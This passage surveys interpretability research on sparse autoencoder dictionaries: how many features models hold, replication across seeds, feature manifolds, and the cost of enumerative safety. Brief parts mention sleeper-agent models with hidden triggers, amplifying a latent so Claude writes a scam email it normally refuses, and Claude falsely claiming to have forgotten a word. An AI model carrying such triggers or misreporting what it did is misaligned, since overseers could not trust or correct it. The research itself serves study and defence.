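They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents replicated, yet many received descriptions that scored well on an automated test. Replication tests therefore detect a problem that the usual interpretability scores miss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that a dictionary can perform well without reproducible features.

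Researchers have since looked for ways to make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. They also cite Cho and colleagues (2025), who found more agreement when they trained autoencoders on text the subject model had written, and Wang and colleagues (2025), who imposed an order on the latents.

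Consistency is useful, but it doesn't prove that the latents are the model's own units. In the plane with twenty features, a rule that always chose the same three arrows would produce the same dictionary every time.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues ask what would follow if the linear representation hypothesis were exactly true, with a fixed list of M features and at most K of them present in any text. They call these the atomic features, or atoms. They also assume that any combination v of up to 2K atoms produces activations Av that satisfy

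‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some constant γ above zero. This means that no such combination cancels out, so two different sets of K atoms can never give the same activations. Some decoder can then recover the atoms, though not necessarily the linear probes behind the stricter capacity limits.

Finally, they assume that the texts are rich enough that every set of K atoms occurs together somewhere, at freely varying strengths. Under these conditions, they prove that the atoms are the only efficient way to describe the activations exactly. No other dictionary can do so with fewer than K active directions. A dictionary with M directions and at most K active must be the same as the original, and a dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some input. If K were 50, a dictionary with just one direction fewer would need at least 100 active directions for some text.

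The proof links each atom to the directions that a competing dictionary needs to rebuild it. For any K atoms, richness requires the competitor to cover all their mixtures with a single set of active directions. If that set has fewer than 2K members, the K atoms have fewer than 2K linked directions between them. Any group of up to 2K atoms also has at least as many linked directions as atoms, because no atom in the group is a mixture of the others. Peng and colleagues show that it follows from these facts about small groups that any n atoms have at least n linked directions. By Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result about matching, each atom can then be paired with a different linked direction, so the competitor needs at least M directions.

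This theorem doesn't apply to the colour-and-shape example because the example isn't rich. A blue-square latent can represent blue and square only in a fixed proportion, so it can't replace the separate latents if their strengths vary independently. The theorem also doesn't exclude different dictionaries with more than M directions, as long as they use at least K of them at once. It identifies the atoms as the most economical units, which is a good reason to count them but doesn't prove that the model computes with them.

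### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are probably too small and never exact, so the uniqueness theorem alone says little about them. The recovery principle is a second theorem that covers such dictionaries. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, with the atoms ranked from most to least common. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom ranked below m. A dictionary of size m then recovers every atom for which

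pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of recovered atoms extends further down the ranking. The theorem requires the dictionary to be close to the best possible for its size and to allow the right number of active latents. Any two atoms must also sometimes occur apart.

The theorem's guarantee can be very weak. If frequencies fall as rank to the power −s, with s above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as m^(1 − 1/s), where m is the dictionary size. At s = 2, making the dictionary 100 times as large increases that number 10-fold. At s = 1.1, close to Zipf's law, making the dictionary 256 times as large increases it only 1.7-fold. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

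The theory also offers an explanation for feature splitting. Suppose a model has atoms for *pet*, *dog* and *cat*, and nearly every mention of a pet is of a dog or a cat. If the dictionary has one latent for this family, the best choice is mostly *pet*, with a little *dog* and *cat*. With two latents, the best choice is one that combines *pet* and *dog* and another that combines *pet* and *cat*, so the general latent disappears. With three, each atom gets its own latent, and the general one returns. Peng and colleagues call the mixtures molecules.

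Families like this violate the assumption that atoms occur apart, so the researchers prove a separate version of the theorem. It guarantees latents that are active on the right texts but doesn't determine their directions. If *dog* is present only when *pet* is, a dictionary can add a fraction of *dog*'s strength to *pet*'s strength and subtract the same fraction of the *pet* direction from the *dog* direction. The two latents still add up to the same vector, and each is active on the same texts as before.

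### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Embedding models turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. The researchers used 90 million texts and trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

If larger dictionaries recover a growing list of atoms, latents in a small dictionary should persist in all the larger ones. Of the latents in the dictionaries of size 4,096, 73 percent for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary, again at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Matching latents by the texts on which they were active, instead of by their directions, gave 60 percent for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron.

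Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of size 16,384 on five collections, including one with Wikipedia-based datasets and another without them. Depending on the pair, 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched. When they instead used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15 percent matched, with a median of 1 percent. Similarity between the collections therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap between dictionaries.

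The theory's most surprising prediction is that a general latent can vanish and then return. This happened with texts that start with the letter *a*. The table gives the share of texts with each two-letter beginning on which the best general *a* latent for Gemini was active:

| Dictionary size | *ab* | *ah* | *ap* | *as* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
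| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate latents for *ab*, *ap* and *as* covered most of what the general latent no longer covered. The largest dictionary had both the general latent and narrower ones for all four prefixes. On average, the two largest dictionaries recovered prefixes, places and biological species best, at every level from general to specific.

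However, the dictionaries differed in more than size. The one with 2,048 latents allowed 32 to be active at once, and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. General latents did vanish and return, but this is weak evidence that size alone brings them back.

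Peng and colleagues apply the same argument to San Francisco. They think that the sparsity penalty in Claude's dictionaries was too strong, and that the latents for the city's landmarks are composites that share a San Francisco component. If so, a dictionary with a weaker penalty should again have a single general latent for the city alongside the specific ones, though only Anthropic could test this.

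### How far the two sets of results conflict

The poor agreement between seeds is consistent with the theory. The recovery principle guarantees only common atoms, and the number it guarantees grows more slowly than the dictionary. The share of latents that replicate should therefore fall in larger dictionaries, even if their number rises. For instance, Paulo and Belrose report that 42 percent of 32,768 latents replicated in one model (about 14,000) and 30 percent of 131,000 in another (about 39,000). Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents in GPT-2 were active more than twice as often as unstable ones.

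In both GPT-2 and Pythia, allowing more active latents made dictionaries from different seeds agree less. If splitting comes from allowing too few, they should have agreed more, because each dictionary would be closer to the atoms. Perhaps the dictionaries already allowed too many active latents, or perhaps these layers don't fit the theory. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows the right number for a real model.

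The theory does not cover features confined to a plane, because any three directions in a plane can be combined so that they cancel, which violates the assumption behind the uniqueness theorem. A similar problem arises if a concept forms a continuous shape instead of a single direction, although Peng and colleagues argue that atoms can produce such shapes too.

A match shows that two latents are related, but they may not represent the same concept. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and in thousands of dimensions two unrelated directions would almost never be that close by chance. However, if *pet* and *dog* are perpendicular, an equal mixture of the two has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. The test could therefore match a latent for the mixture with a latent for *dog* alone. The comparison based on activity is a useful check, and it gave somewhat lower figures.

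The tests also used text embeddings, whereas the best-known counts come from the middle layer of a chat model. An embedding summarises a whole text, and developers train embedding models to place similar texts close together. A chat model's middle layer has a separate set of activations for each token, and these have to support the rest of the model's computation. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such activations next.

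About 30 percent of the latents in the dictionaries of size 4,096 did not persist. They might be molecules that split into atoms, as the theory suggests, or they might have no counterpart in the model. Peng and colleagues used the latents of their largest Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they broke molecules down, but that dictionary may contain molecules too, and there is no larger one to check it against.

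The results are therefore better evidence for a fixed core of features than for a total count. About 2,900 of the 4,096 latents persisted in each embedding model. Comparing the two models' largest dictionaries gave more replicated features, about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activity correlated at 0.7 or higher. These pairs cover only 8 percent of each dictionary, and the full number of atoms, M, remains unknown.

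## Continuous concepts: when one concept takes many units

A direction can vary only in strength, which suits a concept such as sarcasm that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. The days of the week follow one another in a cycle, so a circle suits them better, and it takes only two dimensions. If the days are evenly spaced around the circle, each is 51.4 degrees past the one before, and "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. On a single line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. With a separate perpendicular direction for each day, Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Friday.

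A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous shape in several dimensions. An autoencoder may use many latents to cover one such shape, so its dictionary can have more latents than the model has concepts.

### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in GPT-2 small and in Mistral 7B, an open model from Mistral AI. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in calendar order. Another group gave a similar circle for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century.

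A two-dimensional shape could still be two simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they can vary independently, and dog breeds might fail it because a dog usually has only one. Real features never pass perfectly, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how close they came to passing. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

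Some models also use the circles. On 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the activations to a different day's position on the circle and set everything else in the layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got 8 questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

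It is less clear that the circle of days is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved them towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" shifted the activations about as much.

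Gupta and colleagues also tested whether these shifts affect the model's predictions. For sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activations halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the time of day mostly outside this circle.

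The space between two days also does not seem to represent uncertainty about which day it is. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations for days of the week formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the effect of the preceding text.

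Seven is therefore a natural number of values for weekdays, even if they all belong to one concept. This doesn't settle how to count colour or temperature, which have no fixed list of values and which Gupta and colleagues didn't test.

### Why the values form a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between every pair. For example, hues lie on a wheel and years on a line, while a feature that is only present or absent has a single value. The main assumption is that each value has its own direction and that a small change in the value changes the direction only slightly. The directions must then form the same general kind of shape as the values, so a line of values gives a curve and a wheel gives a loop.

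The other assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between two directions depends only on the distance d between the values. If the similarity is 1 − cd² for some constant c, the tips of the two arrows are √(2c) × d apart. A length along the curve is the sum of many such small steps, so it is proportional to the distance between the values.

In text embeddings from an OpenAI model, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and dates formed a yearly loop. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 formed a curve in nearly perfect order but were unevenly spaced. Distances along the curve matched the logarithm of 2019 minus the year much better than they matched the year itself. On that scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 take up about 4.6 times as much of the curve as those from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues tried the logarithm only after the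 ordinary scale failed, and they chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, so the close fit is suggestive but not strong evidence for that scale.

Such curves often bend through more dimensions than seem necessary to represent their values. Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let later layers compute more functions of a value with weighted sums. If a value z lies on a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z. If the curve also has coordinates for z² and z³, a weighted sum can peak in the middle of the range. When z is a year, for example, such a sum can pick out the 1950s.

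### One curve in Claude

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. To predict where lines will break in a text of limited width, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. Changing the position within those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

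A dictionary with 10 million latents used ten of them to represent this curve. For example, one was active when the line had roughly 35 to 55 characters, and another from 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths showed where the count lay between them. So the same part of the model could count as one concept, six dimensions, ten latents or 150 values. Splitting it into many pieces makes the model harder to understand, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

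*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how five types of autoencoder represent years, weekdays, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. In the tidiest arrangement, a small fixed group of latents would span all the dimensions of a concept's shape and be active together at every point on it. Alternatively, each latent could cover its own stretch of the shape, which researchers call tiling. The autoencoders mixed the two arrangements and used well over one latent per dimension, and the latents overlapped a good deal.

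Some latents responded to a year's final digit, so they were active for one year in each decade, while others responded to the decade. A list of these latents might include entries for years ending in 7 and for the 1980s, but none for the idea of a year.

Bhalla and colleagues think this partly explains why dictionaries trained from different random seeds disagree, since latents can tile a circle equally well from any starting angle. Modell and colleagues similarly conjecture that much feature splitting comes from latents that trace out a curve.

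### Why an autoencoder tiles a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained standard sparse autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing in the four compass directions, are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. But the loss kept falling slightly as the researchers added more, and it levelled off only after the circle had taken up dozens of latents.

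Extra latents help because they lower the total strength, and so the sparsity penalty. With four latents, a point due north needs only the north latent at strength 1. A point to the north-east needs north and east at 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. The total averages 1.27 around the circle. If the encoder always picks the best pair of neighbouring latents, the average falls to 1.05 with eight latents and 1.006 with 24.

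Extra latents on the circle reduce the loss only slightly, but so does learning a rare feature. Suppose the penalty's weight, α, is 0.1 and the circle is present on one token in 100. Going from eight latents to 24 then reduces the average loss per token by about 0.00005, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ for each extra latent. A feature of strength 1 that appears on one token in a million adds 1 to the loss when it appears if it has no latent, and 0.1 if it has one, so learning it reduces the average loss by only 9 × 10⁻⁷. Training would therefore favour sixteen extra latents on the circle over sixteen new features this rare.

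### Sharing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues turn this into a general model of how an autoencoder divides N latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which neither superposition nor absorption respects. The total loss is then

loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is how many latents it gets and L(nᵢ) is the loss on it when it occurs. Frequencies fall as i^−(1+a), the same form as in the quantization model.

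If every feature is either on or off, each needs only one latent. The best use of N latents is then to learn the N most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features found.

Now suppose every feature is a manifold on which the loss falls as n^−b. An extra latent on feature i reduces the total loss by about b × pᵢ × nᵢ^−(1+b). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent would help. This gives

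nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b)) ∝ i^−(1+a)/(1+b)

If b is less than a, the exponent (1+a)/(1+b) is greater than 1. The sum of i^−(1+a)/(1+b) over all features is then finite, so each of the most common features keeps a roughly fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The last feature found is the one whose allocation has dropped to about one latent. Setting nᵢ = 1 gives

features found ∝ N^((1+b)/(1+a))

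At a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so multiplying the number of latents by ten multiplies the number of features found by only five. If b is greater than a, tiling stops helping early enough that the number of features found grows in proportion to N.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others on-or-off, with a = 0.5 and b much smaller. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

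This result depends heavily on a. The table repeats the calculation with b = 0.05 and three values of a:

| a | Features found by 100 million latents |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 92 million |
| 0.34 | 15 million |
| 0.5 | 3 million |

The two smaller values of a are exponents from scaling laws for language models. Michaud and colleagues suggest them as estimates, but very speculative ones, because quanta may not be features. Even one manifold could therefore waste anything from a small part of the dictionary to most of it, and many manifolds could waste more.

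Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate a from how often latents are active in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Plotting frequency against rank gave slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpret as an a of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1+a), so these slopes would mean that a is between −0.43 and −0.26. Tiling would do little harm if a were that low, but the slopes aren't reliable evidence that it is, because tiling makes them shallower by splitting a common feature among many rarely active latents.

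### Points at different distances from the centre

The best evidence against runaway tiling comes from the same paper. Every point on a perfect circle or sphere is the same distance from the origin. When Michaud and colleagues let that distance vary from 0.5 to 2, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. For a circle, that means about four latents, pointing roughly in the four compass directions.

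They don't explain why, but the encoder's fixed offset is a likely reason. To tile a circle, latents need negative offsets that keep each one active only on a narrow arc. With an offset of −0.9, a latent is active within 26 degrees of its own direction for points at distance 1. At distance 2 it is active within 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it is never active. A negative offset that suits one distance therefore works badly at others, whereas four latents with zero offsets work at every distance.

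Distance from the origin does vary in real models. Engels and colleagues found that their groups varied most in how strongly the feature was present, so the circles are better described as cones. The ten latents for Claude's six-dimensional curve also fit the limit of two per dimension. Gurnee and colleagues found similar latents in dictionaries of other sizes.

However, Michaud and colleagues tested only two types of autoencoder, both of which give each latent a fixed threshold. OpenAI's TopK dictionary for GPT-4 has no such threshold. If the offsets are zero, doubling the activations doesn't change which latents score highest, so a TopK autoencoder might keep tiling in cases where the other two types stop.

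If many latents in a real dictionary tiled simple curves, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues found fewer than 100 with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in each of these pairs the neighbour was dead. Heavy tiling of circles is therefore unlikely in that dictionary. The result is weaker evidence against tiling of higher-dimensional shapes, which have room for thousands of latents that aren't nearly parallel. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with b at about 0.05.

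The rate b is also hard to measure for real features because nobody can isolate them individually. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied whole layers instead, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 68 layers of two Gemma models. The shape of a layer's activations was a better predictor than the layer's depth of how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew. In a separate test on 150 artificial shapes, the number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. Curved features could therefore explain some of the error that larger dictionaries fail to remove.

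The results for Gemma are rough, because only two dictionary sizes were available for every layer. They also describe all the features in a layer together, so they don't give a value of b for any one manifold. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know whether real dictionaries waste most of their latents on manifolds, and the later studies haven't settled it.

### A count depends on the resolution

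Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't give a natural count for a continuous concept. Colour could be one concept, or one for each shade that someone chooses to tell apart. With ten steps each for hue, saturation and lightness there are 1,000 colours, and with twenty steps there are 8,000. In general, halving the step size multiplies the count by 2^D for a shape with D dimensions.

One reasonable choice is the finest difference that the model can represent. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the character count from Claude's activations, and the typical error was about 5 characters. If two counts must differ by twice that to be reliably distinguishable, the curve holds about 15 distinct values, not 150. That number would change if we required more or less certainty. The model's precision also varies along the curve, since the latents for longer lines cover wider ranges.

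Researchers could avoid choosing a resolution by counting each shape once. They would first have to work out which latents belong together. Grouping latents by similar direction is unreliable, because latents for distant parts of a shape can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the uncertainty of scientific measurements. They still regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing. A list with a single entry for colour also wouldn't show whether the model can tell crimson from scarlet.

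## What a complete list would cost and what it could show

A complete list of a model's features might let researchers guarantee that the model will never do certain dangerous things. Cunningham and colleagues call this enumerative safety and describe it as an "ambitious dream" of interpretability. They credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues, who hoped a full list would help show that a network has no mechanism for, say, deliberately deceiving people. Someone who read every entry might also notice dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

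To guarantee how a model will behave, researchers would need a list of every feature it uses, an accurate description of each one, and an understanding of how features combine to produce behaviour. The list, descriptions and understanding would also have to hold for inputs unlike any that researchers have tested, because the guarantee would cover those too.

### Presence is easier to show than absence

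Templeton and colleagues found a latent that is active on scam emails. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when they set this latent to ten times its maximum value. This result would hold even if the dictionary lacked 99 percent of the model's other features.

A missing entry is much weaker evidence. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a particular concept, and a search of the list finds nothing. If the list would contain the concept with probability c when the model has it, the chance that the model has it anyway is

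(1 − c) / (2 − c)

At c = 0.6, roughly the share of London boroughs that Claude's largest dictionary covered, the chance falls only from 50 to 29 percent. At c = 0.05 it falls to 49 percent, and at c = 0.99 to 1 percent. At that last level of coverage, if someone searched for 100 independent dangerous concepts and found none of them, there would still be a 63 percent chance that the model had at least one.

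The value of c is probably low for many of the concepts that matter most, because dictionaries tend to miss concepts that are rare in text. Biological weapons are a common enough topic that Claude's largest dictionary has a latent for them. Text about a particular step in making one would be far rarer, especially if the developer had removed such material from the training data.

Some dangerous behaviour might not appear in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues mention sleeper agents, models trained to behave badly only when a certain trigger appears. If the trigger never occurs in the text used to train the dictionary, training can't produce a latent that detects it.

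One of Claude's latents responds both to general discussion of security vulnerabilities and to code that contains one. A dictionary trained on abstract descriptions of a danger might therefore also detect concrete cases of it, even if its training data included none, although Templeton and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary.

It is also hard to test whether a list is complete. Running the model on the autoencoder's copy can reveal large gaps. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40, so the dictionary was clearly missing something.

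Passing the test wouldn't prove much, though. Suppose a dictionary lacks a feature that occurs on one token in a billion, and this adds 10 to the loss on that token, an enormous error. The average loss would rise by only 0.00000001, far too little to notice.

### From concepts to behaviour

A complete list for a capable model would almost certainly include deception, because a model needs the concept to follow a novel or recognise a fraud. Claude's dictionaries have latents for deception, power-seeking and biding one's time. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into these latents, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. Anthropic's summary for a general audience likewise says that a latent for sycophantic praise shows only that Claude could be sycophantic.

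To guarantee that a model won't deceive, researchers would therefore have to show that it never uses its concept of deception to mislead anyone, rather than that it lacks the concept. This requires knowing how features interact.

A billion features can interact in 5 × 10¹⁷ different pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need about 16 years to check them all. Checking every group of three at the same speed would take about 5 billion years. Most combinations never occur, so researchers could skip them, but a guarantee has to cover the unusual combinations too.

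Individual behaviours may be easier to understand. Cunningham and colleagues studied how Pythia-410M completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They replaced the values of selected latents with those from a sentence containing a different name. Changing fairly few latents moved the model's predictions most of the way towards those for the other sentence. The researchers hope that many behaviours each depend on a few features, but this experiment covered one simple task.

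Even when the danger is a specific piece of knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, the absence of that feature from the list wouldn't guarantee safety, because the model might be able to work out the method from ordinary chemistry. Researchers couldn't tell this from the list unless they also knew what the model could do with the features on it.

### What one layer would cost

Dictionaries for small models take little compute to train. Cunningham and colleagues could train one in under an hour on a single graphics processor. The compute required rises steeply with the size of the dictionary.

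A billion latents is a reasonable size to consider, since it is the low end of OpenAI's guess at what a full map would need. Each latent has one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder. If the layer has 10,000 dimensions, which is an assumption because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, the dictionary has

2 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹³ parameters

At 16 bits each, these would take up 40 terabytes.

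Gao and colleagues trained their 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent. At the same ratio, a billion latents need 2.5 trillion tokens. Training a network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

6 × (2 × 10¹³) × (2.5 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A dictionary for one layer would therefore take about 15 times as much compute as training GPT-4 did.

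The amount of text might not have to grow so fast. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before an autoencoder stopped improving grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If 40 billion tokens were enough for the 16-million-latent autoencoder, a billion latents would need about 590 billion tokens and 7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3.5 times GPT-4's training compute. This estimate is probably too low, because the 16-million-latent autoencoder hadn't finished training after 40 billion tokens.

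The table extends both calculations to other sizes:

| Latents | Compute relative to GPT-4, tokens grow as n | Compute relative to GPT-4, tokens grow as n^0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 100 million | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 15 | 3.5 |
| 10 billion | 1,500 | 160 |
| 1 trillion | 15 million | 300,000 |

A dictionary of 100 million latents looks affordable for a large developer, but a trillion is not feasible with this method. The rows for 10 billion and above extrapolate the trends far beyond any size anyone has tested.

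These figures assume that training involves every latent on every token. A TopK autoencoder has to score all its latents to find the k highest, but the remaining steps need only those k. Skipping the other latents in those steps would in principle remove about five sixths of the operations. Training a billion latents would then take between 0.6 and 2.5 times GPT-4's training compute, so the estimate depends almost as much on how the training is implemented as on the amount of text.

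Collecting the activations adds little computation. Running a subject model with 70 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the 3 × 10²⁶ needed for the dictionary.

These estimates are for one layer. If a model had 100 layers and each needed its own billion latents, training them all would take 350 to 1,500 times GPT-4's training compute without the savings from skipping. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in all layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model, and Anthropic called this "cost-prohibitive" in its summary. The arithmetic here is consistent with that but depends on the assumed number of latents, which could be much too high or too low.

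The result still wouldn't be a complete list, because dictionaries of this size would probably miss part of the activations and vary with the random seed. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that models often spread one feature over several layers, which would make it hard to interpret from any single layer.

### Cheaper dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues suggest using a mixture of experts to reduce the computation that dictionaries require. This design divides a network into blocks and uses only a few of them for each input. For instance, a billion latents could form 1,000 blocks of a million each, and a small extra network could send each token to one block. The autoencoder would then evaluate a million latents per token instead of a billion, which would cut the computation almost 1,000-fold.

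This wouldn't reduce the amount of text required. Each block would see about a thousandth of the 2.5 trillion tokens, which is still 2,500 tokens per latent. The list could also contain duplicates, because a common feature such as French could occur on tokens that go to every block. Each block might learn its own latent for it, which would give the same concept up to 1,000 entries.

They also suggest learning rare features from fewer examples. An autoencoder normally learns to rebuild the activations, whether or not the model makes much use of them. It might find important features sooner if it had information about which parts of the activations affect the model's output.

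### Labelling and checking

To label latents automatically, Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 passages of 64 tokens each. GPT-4 described each latent from five of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on ten passages. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Some descriptions were poor. Of the descriptions for the first five latents in one dictionary, the best scored 0.57, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it did not help predict when its latent would be active.

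Automated labelling is fairly cheap compared with training. If describing and scoring a latent takes 2,000 tokens, including the instructions, a billion latents need 2 trillion tokens, which would cost $2 million at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. At one minute per latent, doing the same work by hand would take about 8,300 person-years of full-time work.

But rare latents need far more text. The 50,000 passages contain 3.2 million tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent that was active in fewer than 20 passages. A latent that is active on one token in a billion would need about 20 billion tokens to produce 20 examples. Researchers could avoid a separate search by saving examples during training, but the published procedure would skip nearly all the latents that a billion-latent dictionary adds.

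The most expensive step is checking that a latent is active whenever its description applies. Gao and colleagues call this "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4. The check requires examples of the concept found without using the latent. If the concept occurs once in a billion tokens, a model would have to read about a billion tokens of random text to find one example. Searching for the concept's name is much faster, but it doesn't work for concepts without names or for behaviour that the text never mentions.

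### Looking for the features relevant to a question

Most practical uses don't need a complete list. Templeton and colleagues say that once a dictionary exists, one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find a latent relevant to a particular question.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model can't delete anything from the text in front of it, but it replied that it had forgotten the word. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was among those active just before this answer. When the researchers forced that latent to twice its maximum value, the model gave the word and replied that it couldn't forget it. Forcing a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

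One advantage of dictionaries over linear probes is that nobody has to choose the concept beforehand. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have thought to look for a feature about inner conflict, for example. For a few cases, they also built simple probes by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, most of which didn't change the model's behaviour as expected. Probes built from more examples might have done better.

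A targeted dictionary could also capture rare concepts with less computation. If researchers collected text in which a concept appears once in a million tokens instead of once in a billion, a dictionary of a million latents might be large enough to include it. At 2,500 tokens per latent, training would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the number needed for the billion-latent dictionary. But more examples may not help if the subject model represents the concept only faintly.

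Researchers who search for particular features instead of listing them all give up the ability to find dangers they haven't thought of. A search depends on a prompt that makes the model use the feature, and if a model behaves badly only in circumstances they didn't foresee, they might never write such a prompt.

### Browsing a large list

A person could browse for unexpected entries, but even today's dictionaries are too large to read in full. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present Concept Explorer, a tool that arranges latents on a map. They tested it on 36,864 latents from one layer of SmolLM2, an open model with 135 million parameters. Reading the latents' descriptions at one minute each would take a person about 15 working weeks.

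GPT-5 mini wrote a description of each latent from the 16 passages that activated it most strongly. The tool places latents with similar descriptions close together and at first shows only a selection of them. Users can zoom in on an area to see the rest. Small or isolated groups may contain rare concepts. Marcílio-Jr and Eler found latents for dashes and list markers this way, inside a larger group about punctuation.

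The map's quality depends on the descriptions, some of which are flawed. One covers file extensions, the letter M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes" and "dry", which have no obvious connection. Several others mention text inside double angle brackets, which the researchers had used in their prompt to mark the words that activated the latent. GPT-5 mini probably treated at least some of these markings as part of the text. Many descriptions also repeat one another. At least six in the published sample are about bullets, arrows and similar symbols in menus or lists.

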